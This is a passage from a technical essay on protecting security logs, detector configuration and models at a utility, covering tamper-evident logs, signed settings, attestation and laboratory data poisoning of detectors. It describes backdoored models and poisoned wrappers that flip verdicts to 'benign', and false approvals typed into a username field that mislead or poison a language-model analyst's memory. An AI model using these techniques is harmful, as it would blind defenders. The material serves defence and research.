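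The right-hand column matters because Schneier and Kelsey describe checking only the last tag. They reason that the last running hash depends on every earlier entry, so a valid tag on it should authenticate them all. Ma and Tsudik point out that this fails after a break-in. The running hash uses no secret key, so the intruder can change entry 3, recompute Y₃, Y₄ and Y₅, and tag Y₄ and Y₅ with the genuine keys A₄ and A₅. The old tag on entry 3 no longer matches, but a verifier that checks only the fifth tag won't detect the change.

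An intruder who deletes the whole log is easier to catch. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the server sends A₁ to the verifier in a signed message before it starts logging, and the verifier confirms receipt, so the verifier knows a log should exist.

### Cutting off the end

An intruder usually gains most by removing the latest entries, because they record the break-in. In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the end of the log and presents an older tag as the current one. At the utility, the intruder would delete entry 3 and leave entries 1 and 2, whose tags are genuine.

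The intruder can't write a replacement for entry 3 without A₃, so no further entries can be added to the log. Schneier and Kelsey expected the verifier to detect the missing entries, but Ma and Tsudik reply that it can do so only if it has the log's expected length. A gap of a few minutes would look odd on a busy server, but on a quiet one, nobody may expect an entry before morning. The server could write an entry every minute whether or not anything had happened, but Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate uses computing power and storage inefficiently.

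A server can protect a finished log by writing a closing record and then erasing its last key. An intruder who arrives later can't shorten the log and close it at an earlier point, because the new closing record would need a key that the server has already erased. If the utility closed its log and started a new one every hour, truncation could only affect the current hour's entries. A log with no closing record might have been truncated, but it might also still be open or belong to a server that crashed.

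Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to keep a single tag for the whole log. After entry 3, the server computes

T₃ = hash(T₂, MAC(A₃, entry 3))

and erases T₂ along with A₃. To pass off a two-entry log as complete, the intruder needs T₂, which they can't compute from T₃. This works as long as no copy of T₂ survives elsewhere on the server.

If a log has only one tag, a verifier can tell that something has changed but not where. A changed timestamp in one entry invalidates the tag for a million others. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) look for a compromise with Nitro, a system that keeps one running tag in memory and occasionally saves a copy with the log. The saved copies help an auditor narrow down where the log was changed. Nitro encrypts each copy with a secret value that it doesn't keep, because an intruder could put an old unencrypted copy back and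 delete the entries after it.

Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so in one version of Ma and Tsudik's scheme the server keeps two tags under separate keys, one for ordinary auditors and one for a trusted machine. A dishonest auditor can fool other auditors but not the trusted machine. Another version avoids the problem by using digital signatures instead of MACs.

Engineers can also introduce flaws when they turn a sound scheme into a product. Journald, the logging component of many Linux systems, can seal logs with forward-secure keys. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues report several vulnerabilities in this feature, which they trace to a gap between how the cryptography is modelled and how it is used in a larger system. One missing check let an attacker forge arbitrary logs. Another flaw, according to OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2023-31438*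 (2023), let an attacker truncate a sealed log and then resume sealing without causing an error in the integrity check. The record adds that the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. In a later paper, Dörre and Ottenhues write that the project has merged their patches and that journald's sealing now uses their scheme.

No cryptographic method can physically stop an intruder from deleting a file. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase what it has recorded, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

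### Logs whose operator might cheat

Forward integrity assumes that the logging machine was trustworthy until somebody broke in. That is the wrong assumption if the log's operator has a reason to alter the log. For example, an outside company that runs the utility's SIEM might want to hide an alert that its staff missed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes audit trails for AI agents that use tools, raises the same problem with AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a cloud account. CloudTrail supplies hashes for checking its files, but the check requires trusting Amazon, so it is of little use in a dispute with Amazon.

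Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that nobody trusts the operator at any time. After each new entry, the operator has to sign and publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the entire log up to that point. Readers can then demand an inclusion proof, which shows that a particular entry is in the log, or a consistency proof, which shows that the current log still contains everything in an earlier one. (Crosby and Wallach call these membership and incremental proofs.)

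Both proofs use a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979. For a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h(1) to h(8). They then hash neighbouring pairs, so that h(1–2) = hash(h(1), h(2)), and hash pairs of those to get h(1–4) and h(5–8). Hashing these two together gives the root, R₈, which the operator signs as the commitment.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the entry with three hashes, h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). The reader hashes the entry to get h(3) and computes

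h(3–4) = hash(h(3), h(4))

h(1–4) = hash(h(1–2), h(3–4))

R₈ = hash(h(1–4), h(5–8))

If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. The operator can't pass off an altered entry without finding two inputs that have the same hash.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Eight entries need three hashes and a million need 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

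For a consistency proof, suppose that a reader saw the log when it had six entries and kept the root, R₆ = hash(h(1–4), h(5–6)). The log now has eight. The operator sends h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The reader combines the first two to get the old root, then uses all three to get the new one:

R₈ = hash(h(1–4), hash(h(5–6), h(7–8)))

If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries haven't changed, because the same hashes went into both calculations. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which explains this design, gives the maximum size of a consistency proof as three times the number of levels, or about 60 hashes for a million entries.

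Merkle trees were originally used for data that doesn't change. Crosby and Wallach's version, the history tree, grows with the log. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so the operator can reconstruct the root as it was at any earlier moment. In a test log of 80 million events, the operator needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present. With a chain of running hashes like Schneier and Kelsey's, the proof might need 800 MB, because the reader has to follow every link between the event and the commitment.

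### Proving that a search is complete

An analysing system rarely reads a whole log. The utility's language-model analyst sees only what its software retrieves, perhaps all failed logins from the past hour. A dishonest operator could leave the log intact and omit some entries from the results. One of the journald flaws similarly let an attacker hide entries when somebody filtered the log.

Crosby and Wallach deal with this by storing extra information in the tree. Suppose each failed login is flagged. A branch is also flagged if any entry below it is, and the hashes cover the flags as well as the entries. When the analyst's software asks for all the failed logins, the operator returns them along with the hash of each omitted branch and whether that branch is flagged. If none of the omitted branches is flagged, the results are complete.

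The same method works with other summaries, such as the earliest and latest times in each branch. But the utility has to choose the summaries when it creates the log, so it can't get this kind of proof for a question nobody anticipated. The machine that submits an entry also has to label it correctly. If the machine doesn't flag a failed login, the search will omit that login and still pass the check.

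### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A bank's website sends each connecting browser a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a valid certificate for the bank's name to a criminal, and the bank may not find out.

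*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes how Chrome, as of 2019, checked that certificates with enhanced validation were in a known log before accepting them. A consistency proof shows that the log hasn't since dropped an accepted certificate, and auditors can read the whole log to find certificates that an authority should never have issued.

The log doesn't check whether a certificate is legitimate, so a false certificate can have a valid inclusion proof. The bank, or someone working for it, has to notice that it never asked for that certificate. A criminal may also be able to use a false certificate before auditors can see it, because when an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed period.

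### Two histories for two readers

An operator can pass all of these checks while keeping two different logs. The company that runs the utility's SIEM could show the utility a log without the overlooked alert and show its own auditors a log with it. Both logs only grow, so each reader's inclusion and consistency proofs succeed.

The company then has to maintain both versions indefinitely, because each reader will require later logs to include everything they have already seen. The deception fails as soon as the two readers compare roots. If their logs have the same length, the roots will differ. If one log is longer, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the company can't produce. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* adds that the operator's signature prevents it from disowning the discrepancy, unless it claims that someone else had taken over the server.

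Readers may not know one another, so somebody has to arrange the comparison. In Crosby and Wallach's design, everyone who submits an entry passes the commitment they receive to auditors, who exchange commitments and demand proofs. At least one auditor must be honest, and every commitment must have some chance of an audit, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a commitment can safely tamper with the entries it covers. Alternatively, the operator can publish commitments somewhere everyone sees the same copy, such as a newspaper. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain for this.

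Independent witnesses can make the comparison routine. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any root with too few witness signatures. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to present two histories. That witness signs both, while two honest witnesses see one version and two see the other. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses.

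The utility can get some of this protection from its own machines. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record their running hashes in each other's logs. If the remote-access server had sent Y₃ to the firewall before the break-in, the firewall's log would show that the server once had a third entry, and the truncation attack would fail. An intruder would then have to take over the firewall too.

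### Integrity, truth and completeness

All of these methods protect a log's integrity, meaning that its entries haven't changed since the machine recorded them. Like the MACs on the tank's gauges, they can't show that the entries were true. The false security approval that a visitor typed as a username will still be in the log with a valid tag. If the prompt for the language-model analyst describes the log as "verified", the model could take that as a reason to believe the approval.

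A tamper-evident log's proofs cannot show that the log is complete. An inclusion proof can confirm that an entry is present, and a consistency proof can confirm that no earlier entry has disappeared, but neither covers an event that no sensor recorded. An intruder might use a method that the server doesn't log, add an exclusion to its settings, or alter an entry before the logging software tags it.

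After an intruder takes over the logging server, integrity means little, because the server will tag whatever the intruder has it write. Schneier and Kelsey described this limit, and nearly three decades later *Agent Flight Recorder* accepts it for its own audit trails. Ma and Tsudik note that a trusted server or protected hardware can supply new keys from time to time. This can make a stolen key useless later, but an intruder who still controls the logging server can have it log false events under the new key too.

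The verifier also can't tell from the log when the takeover happened. In the five-entry log, the false entries 4 and 5 have tags as valid as those on the first three. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder could leave the real break-in unrecorded and log a fake one hours later. Investigators who believed the fake time would trust several hours of entries that the intruder had written. To date the takeover, investigators need evidence that the intruder couldn't reach, such as the firewall's records or copies of entries that had already left the server.

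## How configuration can be authenticated

An analysing system can check its configuration before loading it and refuse any settings that the right people haven't approved. A tamper-evident log can show that somebody changed the settings, but it doesn't stop the system from using them.

### Small changes that blind an analysing system

Intruders with administrator access sometimes simply switch security tools off. Staff may notice that a tool has gone silent, though, whereas a tool with one altered setting still appears to work. At the utility, any of these changes would be enough to hide something important:

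| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Adds the remote-access server | Failed logins on that server raise no alarm |
| Threshold | 0.30 m becomes 3.0 m | An attacker can lower one tank gauge's reading by 3 m unnoticed |
| Data sources | Drops the servers' logs | The SIEM receives nothing from the servers, which looks like a quiet night |
| Model | Replaces it with a backdoored copy | Activity containing the attacker's chosen pattern gets the label "benign" |
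| System prompt | Deletes the warning that log text may contain false instructions | The analyst is more likely to believe an approval typed as a username |
| Log retention | 90 days becomes 7 days | Investigators who start work three weeks after a break-in find no record of it |

Some settings are easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues mention the environment variable (a value that a program receives when it starts) that specifies where the model file is. An attacker who changes this variable can make the server load a different model without altering the approved one.

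The code around a language model, often called a wrapper, belongs on the list too. It builds the prompt and processes the model's answer, usually with options from a separate file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the output of fifteen deployed models by changing only the wrapper and its options. They split the trigger between the two files, which made it harder to find by inspecting either file alone. At the utility, such a wrapper could change the analyst's verdict from "malicious" to "benign" after an unaltered model had reached the right answer.

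### Signing the settings

Suppose the utility wants its tank detector to accept only approved settings. It can proceed as follows:

1. An engineer writes the settings in a fixed format that allows only one sequence of bytes for any given set of values.
2. A program hashes each file, including the model, system prompt and wrapper, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. The engineer adds a version number and an expiry date to the manifest.
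4. Several people review the changes, and each signs the manifest with their own private key.
5. Before loading the settings, the detector checks the signatures, the version number, the expiry date and the hash of every file.

Without the fixed format, or canonical serialisation, two files with the same settings could have different hashes because their order or spacing differs. The format also prevents a more dangerous ambiguity, where a file lists the threshold twice and a signer's screen might show the first value while the detector uses the second. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for securing software updates, uses a restricted form of JSON in its examples that doesn't allow decimal fractions. In that format, the utility would write its threshold as 30 cm instead of 0.30 m.

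The utility also has to decide what the detector should do if a check fails, because TUF leaves that to each application. If the detector shut down, an attacker could leave the tank unmonitored just by sending a bad file. It's usually safer for the detector to keep its last valid settings and raise an alarm.

### Two signatures out of three

The utility gives signing keys to its plant engineer, security manager and IT manager, and the detector accepts settings only with valid signatures from any two of them. In January they signed version 7 of the settings, which excluded the remote-access server from alarms during maintenance. Version 8, now in use, removed the exclusion. An attacker has stolen the security manager's key, kept a copy of version 7 and gained control of the network that delivers the settings.

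| Attacker's attempt | Valid signatures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a version 9 with a new exclusion and signs it | 1 | Rejected |
| Signs the same file twice with the stolen key | 1, because each key counts once | Rejected |
| Sends the original version 7 | 2 | Rejected, because 7 is lower than 8 |
| Renumbers version 7 as version 9 and signs it again | 1, because the old signatures no longer match | Rejected |
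| Blocks the real version 9, so that the detector keeps version 8 | 2 | Works until version 8 expires |

Sending version 7 is a rollback attack, and blocking version 9 is a freeze attack. The version number prevents the rollback only if the detector has a record of having seen version 8. A newly rebuilt detector would have no such record and would accept version 7 unless that version had expired. The detector checks the expiry date against its own clock, so an attacker must not be able to set the clock back.

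The version rule also applies to the utility itself. If version 8 is faulty, the staff can't send version 7 again, so they have to sign the old settings as version 9.

Requiring signatures from two of three keys makes key theft much less dangerous. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent. If any one key were enough, the attacker's chance of getting it would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The chance of getting at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Requiring all three signatures would lower the risk further, but then one lost key would block every update. The 0.7% figure greatly understates the risk if all three keys are on the same server, or if the managers sign whatever a colleague sends them.

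### Separate keys for separate jobs

Short expiry dates limit freeze attacks, but three managers won't want to sign a new file every day just to confirm that nothing has changed. TUF solves this by dividing the work among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and the number of signatures required for each role | Offline |
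| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of each targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot | Online, signing automatically |

The timestamp key has to be online, where it is easier to steal, but it can't approve new settings. A thief could use it to keep presenting the same snapshot as current, but only until the snapshot expired. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from the signing-tools project Sigstore, calls the regular timestamp signatures the most controversial part of the design because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat seems broader for a detector, which may miss newly discovered attacks if it is stuck with old rules.

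The targets role can delegate part of its authority. At the utility, plant engineers might sign the tank's alarm thresholds while technicians sign the settings for its gauges. This allows a mix-and-match attack, in which the attacker combines genuine files that were never meant to work together. Suppose the utility switches from centimetres to millimetres. The engineers change the threshold from 30 to 300, and the technicians change the unit. If an attacker delivers the new threshold but holds back the new unit, the detector uses a threshold of 300 cm. Both files have valid signatures, and neither is older than the one the detector already has. The snapshot prevents the attack because it lists the versions that belong together.

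An attacker who briefly obtains enough keys might sign settings with a very large version number, so that every later update looks like a rollback. In TUF, this is known as a fast-forward attack. After the root role replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, each client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which removes the inflated version numbers.

To replace the root keys, a new root file must be signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A machine that has been offline must check every intermediate version in order. If an attacker steals enough root keys to meet the threshold, TUF advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

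TUF works for settings as well as programs because it doesn't interpret the files it delivers. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* mentions a settings file delivered through TUF that specifies which public log Sigstore's signing tools should use.

### Checking what is actually running

All of these checks run on the detector's machine, so an intruder with administrator access to it can replace the checking program with one that accepts everything. Attestation lets another machine detect the replacement by querying protected hardware for a signed statement of what the detector's machine has loaded. Many computers already contain a suitable chip, called a trusted platform module.

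The chip has measurement registers, which software can't set to a value of its choice. In the simplest case, a register R starts at zero when the machine restarts, and software can then only extend it:

R ← hash(R, m)

Here m is the hash of the next component to load. The first start-up code hashes the next program and extends the register before running it. That program does the same for the operating system, and the process continues up to the detector, its settings and its model. For three components, the final value is

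R = hash(hash(hash(0, m₁), m₂), m₃)

A change to any component changes the register's final value. If an intruder replaces the checking program, the system records the replacement's hash before the replacement can run. The intruder can extend the register afterwards, but nobody knows a practical way to choose extensions that bring it to the approved value.

The utility's verifier, on a separate machine, then does three things:

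1. It sends the chip a nonce, which is a random number that it has never used before.
2. It receives a quote, which contains the nonce and the register's value, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. It checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the register's value with the one it calculated from the approved files.

Without the nonce, an intruder could save a quote produced before the break-in and send it each time the verifier requested one. The verifier also needs a record of which chip belongs to which machine, or the intruder could forward the verifier's request to an uncompromised computer.

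Attestation takes effort to maintain, because every software update changes the expected value. It also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the first start-up code, which nothing measures before it runs. If the utility's analyst uses a language model on an outside company's servers, the utility has to trust what the company says about which version is running, unless the company offers a way to attest the model.

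### Signed models

A language model usually comes from another organisation, so the utility also needs a way to check that organisation's signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in the model bundle. These files can include the model's numerical parameters, or weights, the configuration files, and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. If a publisher signed only the weights, an attacker could alter the other files without invalidating the signature.

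Some publishers already use the standard. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed each model during upload and linked the signature to the uploader's account. The software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), is still labelled "alpha". OpenSSF plans to add details such as a model's training data sources to the signed record.

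A signature helps only if somebody checks it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and Le (2026) studied 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as vulnerable. They found references to 3,757 of these models in open-source projects, but no evidence that the projects' code verified where the models came from.

The signature may also cover a different file from the one that people run. People often run large models on modest hardware by downloading a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely, for example in about four bits each instead of sixteen. Somebody other than the developer usually makes this copy, and that person could sign a backdoored copy as easily as a clean one. A user could check the copy by repeating the conversion from the signed original and comparing hashes, but only if its publisher recorded exactly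 how the conversion was done. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for such records in 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models and found no complete record.

The missing information can often be recovered. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any file of the main four-bit type from the published details alone. After they added a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors. The compiler setting affects how the computer rounds its calculations, so two honest people can produce different files from the same original. Even an exact match wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the original weights. The simplest solution is for the utility to quantise the signed original itself and put the hash of the result in its own manifest.

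### A public record of changes

In the Kaggle experiment, every signing event also went into a public transparency log, similar to the logs for website certificates. If somebody steals a signing key and uses it, the key's owner can check the log and notice a signature they didn't make.

The utility could log its settings in the same way. The detector would refuse any manifest without a proof that it was in the log, so an attacker who had stolen two keys could still change the settings, but not secretly. The utility should publish a hash of the manifest rather than the settings themselves, because a list of exclusions would show attackers where to hide. The manifest should include a long random value so that an attacker can't work out the settings by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match.

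The log doesn't prevent the change, and somebody has to read it. If the managers check it once a week, the attacker's settings may stay in place for up to a week.

### Changes after loading

A measurement register records what the machine loaded, but not later changes to its memory. An intruder could let the detector start with approved settings and then alter the threshold in memory, and the next quote would look the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for other programs that attach themselves to the model's process, as a debugging tool does. The utility could also restart the detector regularly from its signed files, which would undo a change made only in memory, although the intruder might make it again.

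An AI agent's long-term memory is harder to protect because it is supposed to change. Suppose the utility's analyst can save notes. An attacker types into the username field that the plant engineer has confirmed all logins from a certain address as maintenance. If the analyst saves this as a fact, the note works like an unsigned exclusion and may affect verdicts long after the original log line is gone.

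The managers can't sign every note. Zhang and colleagues propose recording who or what wrote each memory entry, allowing only privileged processes to write to certain parts of the memory, and attaching to each answer a list of the entries the agent used. With that list, an investigator who finds a false note can find the verdicts it may have affected. The utility could also give notes an expiry date and keep exclusions in the signed settings, where a program outside the model applies them. The analyst might still believe a false note, but the note couldn't stop the other detectors from raising an alarm.

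Some agents read instruction files from their working folders, and researchers have exploited these files in commercial products. A file that can change what an agent is allowed to do is configuration and needs a signature, even if it looks like an ordinary document.

### Authentic settings that are wrong

Signatures show that people approved the settings, but those people may have made a mistake. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an authentic but faulty update for its Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024) describes it as a "content configuration update" meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques. Windows computers that loaded it crashed, many of them repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5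 million affected devices, including machines at hospitals and airlines.

According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash happened because the program that validated updates was built to expect the sensor to supply 21 values for a rule to examine, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier updates had worked because their rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The July update contained a rule that required a particular value there, a kind of rule CrowdStrike had never tested. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

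The crash was an accident, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that an attacker could not have exploited the bug. Authentication could not have prevented the crash, because the update came from CrowdStrike and was the newest version, and attestation would only have confirmed that customers' computers had loaded it correctly.

Testing and gradual release would have been more useful. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Explains Why Bad Update Was Not Properly Tested* reports that CrowdStrike rigorously tested changes to the sensor's code and let customers choose which computers received them. The company handled its rapid updates to detection content differently, although a bad content update could also crash a computer. Intelligent CISO's *CrowdStrike releases preliminary Post Incident Review into global Microsoft outage* lists remedies that include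 releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over them.

Staged release conflicts with preventing freeze attacks, because it deliberately leaves some computers with old settings for a while. The utility might send new settings to a spare detector an hour before the main one, or a day before if the change isn't urgent. TUF can deliver the update to both, but the utility has to decide how long to wait.

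The CrowdStrike failure was obvious within minutes, but if the utility's managers signed a threshold of 300 cm by mistake, nothing would crash and the detector would report that all was well. To catch such a mistake before signing, they could run last month's telemetry through the old and new settings and see which alarms disappear. After signing, they could regularly send the detector a false reading that should trigger an alarm and check that it does.

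## Laboratory experiments with poisoned detectors and falsified sensors

A detector with correctly signed settings can still give wrong verdicts if an attacker supplied some of its training data. Researchers study this by poisoning a detector in the laboratory, then measuring how often it misses the attacks it was poisoned to miss (the attack success rate) and how accurate it remains on clean data. The worst result for a defender is a high attack success rate with normal accuracy on clean data, because routine testing wouldn't reveal the problem.

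### Early attacks on spam filters and network monitors

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how an attacker who could only send email could attack SpamBayes, a popular free filter. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, the victim correctly labels them as spam, and when the filter retrains, it treats those words as signs of spam. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail but hardly changed how it classified real spam.

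The 101 messages made up 1% of the training set by number, but each was very long. In a test with 204 messages, the attacker's mail contained more than six times as many words as the original 10,000 messages.

In a more targeted version, the attacker tried to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in the target email. This changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, although there were only 20.

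Nelson and colleagues also tried an early form of data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious records before training. Their method trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter much worse. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary-style message and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't distinguish the targeted messages from ordinary spam, because the targeted messages were meant to make the filter misclassify an email that hadn't arrived yet.

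Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, then studied a detector for large computer networks that used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and the detector flagged traffic that didn't fit them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra traffic along it at irregular times, so that the detector learns large swings on that route as a normal pattern. Letting the detector learn more patterns didn't help. As a defence, the researchers replaced PCA with a robust version that gives extreme measurements less influence. It resisted the poisoning and raised far fewer false alarms than ordinary PCA on poisoned data.

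Spreading such an attack over several rounds of retraining became known as "boiling the frog". *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to several kinds of intrusion classifier. In each round, the attacker added records that the current classifier accepted as normal but that lay close to its boundary with attacks. After a few rounds, the boundary had moved and the classifiers detected far fewer attacks.

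### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, looked for a realistic way to plant a backdoor. Security companies train their classifiers partly on files from public services, where anyone can submit a program and several antivirus engines label it. An attacker can't choose the labels, but can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The engines correctly label these programs as benign, and the classifier may learn to associate the trigger with benign files. The attacker later puts the same trigger in malware to make the classifier label it benign.

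To choose the trigger, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of a file pushed the classifier towards "malicious" or "benign". The attack works best when few clean files resemble the poisoned ones, because similar clean files counteract the poisoning. The researchers tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge and control, including one limited to changes that kept the program working. They also wrote a tool that planted triggers in real Windows programs. The attack succeeded in many of these settings, on Windows, PDF and Android files.

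Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, followed this up by testing whether sanitisation could find the poisoned files. They poisoned 1% of the training data from two collections of Windows file data, which is at most 1,200 of 120,000 records for EMBER 2018 and 2,080 of 208,000 for EMBER 2024. They kept the features in the trigger the same and varied their values. The sanitiser was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags the records that end up alone after few splits.

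| Values in the trigger | Attack success, 2018 | Poison caught, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Poison caught, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rarest in the data | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Benign-looking values that occur together (Severi's stealthier method) | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Values near the top of the usual range | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

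Accuracy on clean files stayed between about 98% and 99% throughout. The success rates are for a classifier trained on all the poisoned data. Running the sanitiser first would have defeated the attack in the first row, but it would have left most of the poison in place for the other triggers. Two other sanitisers did somewhat better or worse, but neither caught more than 44% of the poison on the last two kinds of trigger.

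These results are averages of three runs, and some varied widely. They also depend on the attacker poisoning benign files that resemble malware. When the researchers picked benign files at random, the rarest-value trigger's success rate on the 2024 data fell from 99% to 16%. Utomo and colleagues changed only the numerical descriptions of files and didn't build working programs with these triggers.

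One per cent is also a lot of data for a commercial product. Severi and colleagues say that vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so an attacker would have to get at least 100,000 harmless programs into the training set to supply 1% of it.

### A backdoor from about 130 network records

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports success with a much smaller share, 0.001% of the training data. The detector is a neural network that classifies flows, which are summaries of individual exchanges between two machines, with features such as duration and packets per second. The attacker can alter some of the training data but can't see inside the model.

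The experiment used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated normal traffic and attacks. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, count 16,232,944 flows in it. Spelter and colleagues trained on 80% of the data after removing invalid records, so 0.001% of the training data is at most about 130 flows.

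With some triggers, so few flows gave a nearly perfect average attack success rate across botnet traffic, password guessing and two kinds of flooding attack. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%. But in one set of tests on password guessing, a poisoning rate of 0.001% gave a success rate of only 28%. The success rate rose to 79% at 0.002%, or about 260 flows, and to 100% at 0.005%, or about 650 flows.

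The strongest single triggers were timing features: the total time between packets in each direction and the longest gap between packets. Packet rates needed much more poison. Spelter and colleagues measured this difference but didn't explain it. A likely reason is that the gaps in a flow can total almost anything from a tiny fraction of a second to minutes, so an attacker can easily find a value that few clean records share. Clean records fill the range of packet rates more densely, because floods and password guessing already stand out by their rate. Two packet rates together made a very strong trigger even at the lowest shares of poison tested, which fits this explanation because a combination can be rare even if each value is common.

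Timing features may also have been a weak point before any poisoning. In one test the researchers poisoned a packet rate, then searched for single-feature changes that made attacks look benign. Changing any one of four unpoisoned timing features worked on about 80% of attack records, and the changes were smaller than those the poisoned feature needed. Utomo and colleagues counted a success only if a clean model would have caught the same malware with the trigger in it. Spelter and colleagues didn't exclude attacks that a clean model would also have missed, so some of their "backdoor" successes may be ordinary evasion.

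The paper also doesn't explain how the altered records came to be labelled "benign", or how an attacker would produce them with real traffic. The single-feature tests changed one number in a table, but an attacker at the utility who waited longer between password guesses would change the gaps, the duration and the packet rate together.

### Finding and removing the backdoor

To find the trigger, Spelter and colleagues change one feature at a time and record the smallest change that makes attacks look benign and how often it works. These results alone are misleading because even clean models are sensitive to some features. In the test with the poisoned packet rate, that feature came 21st in the list.

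The researchers therefore run the same search on a second model, which they train on a small set of trusted data to reproduce benign behaviour. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The features on which the two models differ most get the highest suspicion scores. The poisoned packet rate now ranked first. Flow duration also ranked first when it was the trigger, scoring 1.07 against 0.67 for the next feature. When the trigger was the total time between returning packets, that feature ranked second, just behind a related packet rate.

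An investigator who checked the top few features would have found the trigger in all three cases. However, the method scales each difference against the largest one, so the feature with the largest difference always scores at least 0.67, even in a clean model. A high score helps locate a backdoor but doesn't prove that one exists.

Once the defenders know the trigger, they can remove the poisoned records and retrain. If they no longer have the training data, they can prune the model instead. Spelter and colleagues looked for neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger, disabled them one after another, and then trained the model a little more on new, clean data. For password guessing, the results were:

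| Training data poisoned | Flows, at most | Attack success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 100% | 1% |

The 26% is hard to explain because it occurred at the lowest poisoning share that gave the attacker complete success, while more heavily poisoned models were easy to repair. A defender who had pruned that model would need to test it again before trusting it.

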